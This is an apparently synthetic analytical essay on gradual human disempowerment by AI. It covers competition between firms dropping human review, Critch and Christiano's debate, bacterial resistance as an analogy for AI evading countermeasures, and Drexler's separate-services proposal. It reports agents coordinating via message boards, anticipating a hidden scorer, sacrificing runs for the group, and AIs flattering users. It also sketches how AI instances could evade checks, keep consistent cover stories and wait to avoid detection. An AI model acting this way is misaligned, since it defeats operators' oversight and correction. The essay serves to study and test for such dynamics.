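| 20 | 133 | 336 | 28% |
| 30 | 216 | 872 | 20% |

Over the 30 years, no firm changed its policy, and the reviewing firms more than quadrupled their output. Yet the share of total output that people reviewed fell from a half to a fifth, which no firm or AI had aimed for.

Changing one firm makes little difference. Suppose each group consists of ten equal firms. If a regulator persuades one of the faster firms to review its decisions from the start, the reviewing firms' share after 30 years is 23% instead of 20%. If the regulator closes that firm instead, their share is 22%.

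The table also assumes that no firm gives up review to keep pace with its rivals, although firms do this in Critch's story. If firms producing 5% of the reviewing group's output gave up review each year, the group's final share would be about 3.5%.

If all firms must review, reviewing firms' share stays at 100%, but total output after 30 years is about 430 units instead of 1,090. A country that exempted its own firms would recreate the split between firms that review and firms that don't. If review doesn't slow firms down, both groups grow at 10% and the reviewing firms keep their half of the market. The result depends on how much review slows a firm, which is also the subject of much of the argument about Critch's story.

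### Christiano's objection and Critch's answers

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in the comments on Critch's post, that the story also requires the AI to be misaligned. Competition can explain why firms produce as much as possible, but not what happens to the proceeds. A fully automated firm that serves its shareholders can join the production web, work as efficiently as any other firm and still pay its shareholders. If food and oxygen run short, AIs that serve people should work as hard to secure them as to supply factories with electricity. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would warn its board and ask for help preventing it.

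Christiano also thought that preserving human values would cost very little. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income in an economy where the average was 99% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller, at about a third:

10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69.

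In the example of the two groups of firms, if review reduced a firm's growth rate by the same 4% instead of by half, the reviewing firms would grow by 9.6% a year and still have 47% of output after 30 years. Their share would take more than 380 years to fall to 20%.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small shortfalls add up. He described an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to stop holding them. The system follows its board's instructions at every step, but it warns that its decisions will now match the board's wishes less closely. The board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

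Christiano answered that this system is misaligned because it keeps its owners satisfied with individual decisions while moving further and further from what they really want, which is what alignment research tries to prevent. To some extent, the two were using "aligned" differently. Critch applied it to a system that follows its board's instructions under competitive pressure, whereas Christiano expected an aligned system to keep serving the board's deeper interests and to hand back control when asked.

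They also disagreed about what would happen. Critch expected the parts of rival societies that specialise in production to cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do, and eventually overwhelm those societies. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He questioned why American and Chinese manufacturers would share their methods, when a firm that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but he didn't work out a detailed case.

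Another commenter argued that a handful of governments and the companies under their authority could force a slowdown, and that governments already regulate companies over much smaller dangers. If honest AI advisers told leaders that competition was about to kill everyone, the commenter reasoned, those leaders would want to stop it and be able to. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually lose control and humanity would die out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

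Critch agreed that the story depends on both misalignment and a failure to coordinate, and would be much less plausible without either one. He still disagrees with Christiano, who expects that once AIs reliably serve their owners, looking after human interests will take too few resources for competition to matter much. Critch expects companies to deploy systems as soon as they are reliable enough to provide an advantage, which may be well before they are reliable enough to be safe for everyone.

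### When institutions no longer need people

Christiano's objection relies on owners and governments keeping enough power to act. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that much of this power comes from institutions' need for human work, and could disappear if that need does. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they can't function without them. This is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever had to do without human labour.

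About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because they earn money by doing useful work, and growers, drivers and baristas supply it because they want to earn money too. If AI replaces human labour, wages stop being the main way people get money, and most people lose their influence over what the economy produces.

Suppose a government collects £100 in tax, £60 of it from workers. If a tenth of the workers go on strike and pay no tax, the government loses £6. If AI later does most of the work and workers contribute only £5, the same strike costs the government 50p. The workers still have the right to strike, but the government has much less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. They also note that soldiers and officials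 can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people while it still relies on people to do those jobs.

**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other would not have this limit. An early, fairly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about Sydney online, their posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

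Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody has to starve. But citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, so the government gains power over them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence both the law and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

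Companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to competitors that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take over, which makes those jobs easier for AI to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of control that could happen even if each AI followed its own instructions, so inspecting individual systems for hidden goals would not reveal it.

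### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Reactions to the argument differ widely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), expects its conclusion to come true by default, even if developers learn to align AI with its users and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is much more sceptical. Davidson accepts that human wages could disappear, but argues that people would still own the companies and machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. He therefore expects a small group of people, the leaders of a few countries and companies, to hold enormous power. He doubts that they would lose it, because they would deal with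 each other repeatedly and could ask truthful AIs where their choices were leading. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

One of the paper's authors replied that ownership may not amount to control. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and income collected in someone's name isn't necessarily theirs to spend. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. A commenter objected that British kings had to be forced to give up power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and later kings gave way under the threat of something similar.

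The example does show that one party can hold formal power while another holds real power, but the objection is a good one, because the argument works only if this happens without a fight that alerts everyone. It also matters who loses power. If a few owners keep control of their AIs while everyone else becomes powerless, that could be a disaster, but the AIs would not have steered outcomes against their operators, because the people who lost power never operated the systems.

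Davidson also builds a stronger version of the argument, which he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant losses, so firms sell more of these. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and the minority who want to know the truth lose ground because they are slower to deploy AI. The argument requires these AIs to be somewhat misaligned, but not to seek power. Davidson doubts that this middle level of alignment would last, because millions of very fast AIs would be working on the problem.

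### Resistance and the evidence so far

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include the feedback that worsens the loss of control but omit the feedback that would slow it. People have organised against technology that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI.

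These protests make it less likely that people will become powerless without noticing. They are weaker evidence about whether resistance will work. Jedlička acknowledges that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, though he thinks they could grow. A screenwriters' strike puts pressure on studios because studios need screenwriters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage. A group of workers who won concessions after AI had already replaced them would be better evidence against the mechanism.

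Jedlička also expects different regions to follow different paths, because the European Union and China have binding rules on AI while the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. This counts against a uniform worldwide outcome, but the market-share example also starts with firms under different rules. A strict region could keep control of its own firms and still see its share of the world economy shrink, unless it applied its rules to imports or persuaded other regions to adopt them.

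Researchers could test the argument's predictions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A rise in these figures would show that institutions need people less, but to support the full claim, researchers would also have to show that institutions respond less to people as a result. For example, they could look for evidence that governments give less weight to what voters want in places where AI does more of the work. The protests and laws of recent years don't show whether that is happening.

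### Who is steering?

Suppose the invoice company has one competitor, and each must decide whether to have people review its AI's payments. The yearly profits below are invented and include the losses both companies suffer when unreviewed payments make suppliers distrust the whole industry.

| | Competitor reviews | Competitor doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The company reviews** | £10m each | Company £3m, competitor £12m |
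| **The company doesn't** | Company £12m, competitor £3m | £6m each |

The company earns more by dropping review whatever the competitor does, and the competitor is in the same position. They both drop it and earn £6 million, although both would prefer to earn £10 million. The operators themselves lose here, unlike the sellers in the pricing experiments, who gained at their customers' expense.

Each company still controls its own AI. If a company orders its AI to wait for human review, the AI waits, so nothing has steered outcomes against the company at this level.

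The answer is different for the two companies together. They reach an outcome neither wants, whether both, one or neither reviews at the start. Neither can correct it alone, because a company that restores review sees its earnings fall from £6 million to £3 million and so has reason to drop review again. But a correction that applies to both companies works. If a regulator fines any company £4 million a year for dropping review, each earns more by reviewing, whatever the other does, and both return to earning £10 million.

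One can reasonably describe this as people failing to coordinate. If the companies replaced their AIs with obedient clerks who worked faster when nobody checked them, the profits and the result could be the same. The AIs speed up the process but don't choose its direction, and they would accept review at any time. Christiano similarly noted that Critch's argument seems to apply equally to people trading with each other. On this view, the remedy is a law or treaty, and looking for the fault inside the AIs would waste time and excuse the boards that made the decisions.

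This arguably counts as out-steering, because the definition of steering doesn't require an agent. The faulty thermostat cancelled every turn of the dial without having a plan, and a competitive market can do the same to any company that tries to change course alone. The difference between AIs and clerks also becomes important over time. Clerks vote, spend their wages and can refuse to work, so an economy that depends on them has to keep them alive and reasonably content. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, replacing clerks with AIs weakens the people who would have to agree on a joint correction and enforce it, so the AIs would be part of the reason the outcome persisted.

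The right description depends on why a joint correction fails. If governments could require review everywhere but can't agree to do it, people have failed to coordinate. If they do agree, but automated companies keep the old outcome in place without orders from their owners, for example by hiding transactions or moving business elsewhere, the AIs have steered the outcome against people's efforts to change it. The third version of Critch's story has elements of both. Some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments could do it only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

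## What a single planner can do that a collective cannot

Competition can keep an unwanted outcome in place, but preparing for a treaty that governments haven't signed yet takes a planner. This difference is the basis of a strong argument that AI systems must form a single agent to steer outcomes against their operators.

1. Operators respond when something goes wrong.
2. To keep prevailing, a process must overcome responses it has not yet met.
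3. That takes a model of the operators and a goal, both in one place.
4. So only a unified agent can out-steer its operators for long.

Operators mostly respond to harm, but not when they haven't noticed it, as with a £1 overpayment hidden by £100 of noise, and they may tolerate it if stopping the system would be worse for them. But an outcome that persists because nobody has tried to correct it doesn't meet the third part of the test, so those cases don't count against the argument.

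### Adapting without foresight

Bacteria have evolved resistance to most of the drugs that people use against them, without any planning. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, report that most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to penicillin six years after its introduction. Random mutations make a few cells harder to kill, the drug kills the others, and the descendants of the survivors take over. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* uses a model of the virus to show that resistant variants already present before treatment can explain why resistance often appears in the first year of treatment.

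So a process can lose to a new response at first and still prevail later, but only if some of it survives the first encounter and passes on whatever saved it. The second premise is therefore too strong.

AI instances with frozen weights don't reproduce, so something else has to preserve the behaviors that worked. Training can preserve a behavior by rewarding it, as OpenAI's training sometimes did with improvised message channels. A shared notes file can also preserve what worked, as can a company that keeps whichever configuration gets the best results.

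Suppose the invoice company adds a new check on payments, and one in 50 ways of padding a payment gets past it. One instance that tried a random way each week would need about 50 weeks to succeed. If 1,000 instances each tried one, about 20 would succeed in the first week, and a note in a shared file would let all the others copy the successful methods in the second. Large numbers can make up for a lack of foresight, but the other 980 or so attempts would fail, and each failure would give the company a chance to notice.

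### When operators can outpace it

Resistance to vaccines is much rarer than resistance to drugs, although both put heavy pressure on a pathogen. Kennedy and Read give two reasons. Vaccines usually act before an infection has grown, whereas doctors usually prescribe drugs once a patient has symptoms. Vaccines also prompt the immune system to attack many targets at once, while a drug often blocks a single step in the pathogen's chemistry. After a tetanus booster, for example, a healthy person may have about 100 different antibodies against the toxin.

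A rough calculation shows how much this helps. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* models an infection of 10 billion bacteria, using three different probabilities of a drug-resistance mutation. If we treat each probability as the chance that any one cell is already resistant, and assume that resistance to one drug is independent of resistance to another, the expected numbers of resistant cells are as follows.

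| Chance that a cell resists a given drug | Cells that resist one drug | Cells that resist two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.1 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

If 1 in 1 billion bacteria resists each drug, a single drug would leave about ten survivors in the full infection, and two drugs together would almost certainly leave none. Treating early, when there are only 1 million bacteria, has a similar effect, cutting the expected number that resist a single drug from 10 to 0.001. But if 1 in 100,000 resists each drug, even two drugs leave one survivor on average in the full infection.

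The weak point is the assumption of independence. Four lineages of a bacterium that infects farmed salmon and trout each escaped a vaccine through a single mutation that protected it against several kinds of immune attack. Acting early also fails if it leaves the pathogen room to grow. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus overcame two generations of them. Treating HIV with three drugs drastically reduced resistance, but according to *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*, resistance can still evolve after years of successful treatment, often one mutation at a time. *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics* describes the evidence on antibiotic combinations as conflicting.

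Operators who rely on one countermeasure at a time need a steady supply of new ones. *Changing Priorities in Vaccinology* describes how this approach worked for antibiotics until the 1970s, when discoveries began to slow. US regulators approved 16 antibiotics between 1983 and 1987 but only two between 2008 and 2012, according to *Detection of Quorum-Sensing Molecules for Pathogenic Molecules Using Cell-Based and Cell-Free Biosensors*. If resistance takes six years to develop and a replacement takes ten, doctors have no working drug for four years of every ten.

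An AI operator could imitate the vaccines by applying several independent corrections early and at the same time. OpenAI's agents soon recovered from losing their first message board, but not from the later removal of both the shared service and the models.

Smallpox never recovered from vaccination, because no strain emerged that could spread between vaccinated people. A process without foresight, such as evolution, can't recover from a countermeasure that leaves nothing alive. A planner that foresaw the countermeasure might hide from it or stop people from using it. Foresight therefore matters most when operators have one decisive correction, such as a complete shutdown, and are willing to use it.

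### Plans that no member holds whole

Under the third premise, the model of the operators and the goal are held in one place, but organisations routinely achieve their aims without this. Suppose a government proposes a tax that would hurt a company. A lawyer reads the draft bill, an accountant estimates the cost, and the directors approve a move abroad after reading a one-page summary. A property manager who has never heard of the bill finds an office, and the company leaves before the tax takes effect.

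The lawyer understood the government, the directors had the goal, and other people did the planning and the work. Different AI systems could divide these roles too. A chatbot already does the planning when someone asks it for advice and then follows the advice.

The company's staff are organized, though. They report to managers and take instructions from them, and wages give them a reason to serve a goal they may not care about. What the lawyer learns has to affect what the property manager does, even if the two never meet. Different members of a collection can hold different parts of a plan as long as something connects them, and a collection with good enough connections is close to being a unified agent in the sense used here.

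The comparison with bacteria also leaves out that a single language-model instance can form a reasonable picture of its operator, while no bacterium can model a doctor. A thousand instances could each foresee the same correction and prepare for it without a common plan. OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026, when many of them prepared for the same nonexistent scorer without needing a central planner to anticipate it.

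So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. A process can outlast operators who keep finding new responses if enough of it survives each response, or if its parts can foresee the responses and act in time. Neither condition requires a single planner, although a single planner makes the second much easier to meet.

### Where unity helps

A loose group can match a single planner most easily at acting before a countermeasure arrives. Its members need to see the warning themselves or hear about it from one that has. They also need a reason to respond, which they have if the countermeasure threatens something useful to all of them.

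Holding back until an attempt will succeed is much harder, because one early attempt can alert the operators. Suppose 1,000 instances would all do best by waiting ten weeks, and each has a 0.1% chance per week of trying too soon. If they act independently, the chance that all of them wait is

0.999^(1,000 × 10) ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. Some bacteria manage a kind of patience through quorum sensing. They release signal molecules and turn on certain behaviours, such as producing toxins, only when the concentration shows that there are many of them. No bacterium plans this, but the threshold is a product of past infections and can't anticipate a new drug. AI instances could follow a similar rule and wait until enough others had posted on a message board. An operator who found the board could count the posts too.

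A deception has to be consistent, because operators can question instances separately and compare their answers. A unified agent can give every part the same story, while separate instances have to agree on one or happen to invent the same one. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies agreed on simple questions 58% of the time. If they agreed on a cover story equally often, about 19 of the 45 pairs among ten copies would give different accounts (0.42 × 45). But a loose group may not need to lie. The three checkers whose invoices together broke the monthly limit could each truthfully report that they had followed their instructions.

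The last advantage is being able to give up something now for a larger gain later. Stockfish will sacrifice its queen to force checkmate. Natural selection can't favour a mutation that harms a bacterium today just because it would help against next year's drug. Separate planners can make sacrifices, but the one that makes them is often not the one that gains, so it needs to expect something in return or to care about the others. Some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for the group, though many believed they had little left to lose. A unified agent doesn't have this problem because the loss and the gain count towards the same goal.

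The capacity for patience and sacrifice is therefore the strongest reason to worry specifically about AI systems forming a single agent. A system would also need that capacity to prepare for a decisive correction without giving its operators a reason to use it.

### Drexler's case for separate services

If unity adds these abilities, dividing AI into separate systems should protect people. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case for doing so. It proposes that AI could reach and exceed human ability across all tasks as a collection of "comprehensive AI services", each with a bounded job. A translation service, for example, may need to know a great deal about the world, but it only turns one text into another. Developing new services would be another of these jobs.

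Drexler argued that a collection of AI systems would not naturally behave as one agent. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents, and agents that each act rationally can still reach a result worse for all of them. A client can also take a question to either of two competing services, which would be pointless if the two were a single agent.

Drexler wanted operators to exploit competition between AI systems. Several systems would propose a design, others would criticise it, and others would try to break it. The usual objection is that very capable systems would collude against their operators. Drexler answered by listing conditions that make collusion easier.

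- There are few actors.
- The scheme works even if some of them refuse to take part.
- The actors are alike, for example in their histories and aims.
- They deal with one another repeatedly, and all can see what the others do.
- They all know that these conditions hold.

Operators can avoid creating a single planner by using many different systems, giving each only the information its task requires, and keeping no memory between tasks. Just one honest critic could then stop a plan to steer outcomes against the operators.

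OpenAI's agents in July met most of these conditions even though there were many of them, because nearly all ran on one model, they could all read the board, and the attack didn't depend on any particular agent. Drexler's protection depends on giving a critic the power to stop the work, because the other agents could otherwise ignore its objections.

Using critics to check a plan also depends on the critics being different. Suppose ten critics each have a 30% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw in a plan. If they work independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one spots it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If they are copies that overlook the same things, the chance stays at 30%. Drexler accepted that checks need diversity and expected developers to provide it. This may be harder than he thought, because Kim and colleagues found similar errors even in accurate models from different companies. Still, critics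 that share a blind spot haven't agreed to hide anything, and an operator can improve the checking by adding a person or a different kind of test.

The number of rivals also matters. Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* compares the fear of a few powerful AI agents with the fear of a few big firms coordinating in private. Services owned by two or three such firms would provide fewer checks than Drexler's picture suggests.

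### Whether the services would stay separate

Critics doubt that bounded services would last. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* answers Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", which would give people information and leave every action to them. Branwen argues that competition would push people out of decision-making. If a human accounts for half of a trading system's decision time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed, so a firm can remove that limit only by removing the human. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first improved the computers' play, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly lost them games.

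Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem. It can also choose only to answer questions, so with enough data it should at least match a tool. The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a tool for the best plan, the plan may well involve using the tool as an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents anyway, because their customers want them.

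These are good reasons to expect that many services will become agents, but weaker reasons to expect that they will become a single agent. Two competing banks, for example, could each replace a trading tool with an agent, and the two agents could work against each other.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more direct argument for joining systems together. It compares three designs. Bounded services leave decisions about action to people. "Cartesian agents", the usual design today, combine a trained model with a scaffold. Integrated agents learn to do more of the scaffold's work themselves. The scaffold makes today's agents easy to inspect, but it and the model can exchange only text, and small changes in the format of that text can change what the agent does.

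The paper predicts that AI products will gradually become more integrated unless someone acts to prevent it. As companies train models on the results of long tasks, the models learn when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors, all of which the scaffold used to control. This would make each product more unified, though it wouldn't merge the products of different companies.

Drexler conceded much of this from the start. He saw no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents and warned that services might together develop agent-like behaviour unintentionally. His later article, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, accepts that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He hopes that by then people will have capable services to help manage them. Those services would have to remain separate from the agents they check, and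 commercial pressure works against that separation.

### Correcting one agent and correcting many

A unified agent has one goal, so an operator who changes that goal changes what every part does. But the agent may see the change coming and resist it, or pretend to accept it. The members of a loose collective may not resist at all, but the operator has to reach nearly all of them. A correction that works on 99% of 1,000 instances leaves ten uncorrected. That removes 99% of the harm if each instance does only its own small share, but the harm can return in full if one of the ten can teach new instances what the others knew.

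A collective with no single leader can also lose important members and continue, as OpenAI's agents did after July 12.

Whether AI systems have a single off switch depends more on who owns the computers than on how unified the systems are, although people often say that a collective has none. OpenAI's many agents all relied on one company's models and one shared service, whereas the AI systems of rival companies have no common switch. A unified agent that had copied itself onto computers in several countries would not have one either.

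In a Cartesian agent, an operator can, without changing the model, remove a permission, limit how often the agent acts or change the rule for stopping it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* expects integrated agents to have fewer of these external controls. Operators would then have to rely more on testing whether the agent accepts correction, and this is hardest to establish when the agent knows what the test is for.

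### Announcing a countermeasure before using it

Operators can learn which kind of process they face by watching when its behaviour changes. A process that adapts by trial and selection changes after it meets a countermeasure, while one with foresight can change as soon as it learns that a countermeasure is coming.

Suppose the invoice company has 40 separate deployments that keep overpaying suppliers. It plans to have a person check every payment above £5,000 from the first of next month. The deployments could evade this check by splitting large payments into amounts just below £5,000. The company randomly assigns the deployments to four groups of ten.

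| What the company does | If the process adapts only by trial | If the process anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the check and applies it | Splitting starts after the first | Splitting can start before the first |
| Applies the check without announcing it | Splitting starts after the first | Splitting starts after the first |
| Announces the check but never applies it | No change | Splitting can start anyway |
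| Does neither | No change | No change |

The last group is necessary because some deployments may already split payments, just as some HIV variants resist a drug before any patient takes it. Early splitting counts as anticipation only if it is more common where the company made the announcement.

Early splitting would show foresight, but not necessarily a single planner, because seventeen checkers that read the same announcement might each decide to split payments. To tell the two apart, the company could inform only one checker in each deployment, as in the earlier test of whether a deployment acts as one agent. If the others then start to split payments too, they are acting on shared information. If only the informed checker changes, it is planning ahead but not directing the rest.

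A negative result is harder to interpret, because a patient planner might realise that an early reaction would give it away and do nothing until the company stopped looking. The company could discourage this by announcing a check that would end the overpayments for good, so that a planner that waited would lose everything it hoped to gain.

In July, OpenAI's agents in effect did what the third row of the table describes. They anticipated that a scorer would read their transcripts, though nobody had told them so, and changed their behavior because of it. This isn't evidence of a single planner, because most of the agents ran on the same model, and they could read the same thing in a paper and on a message board.
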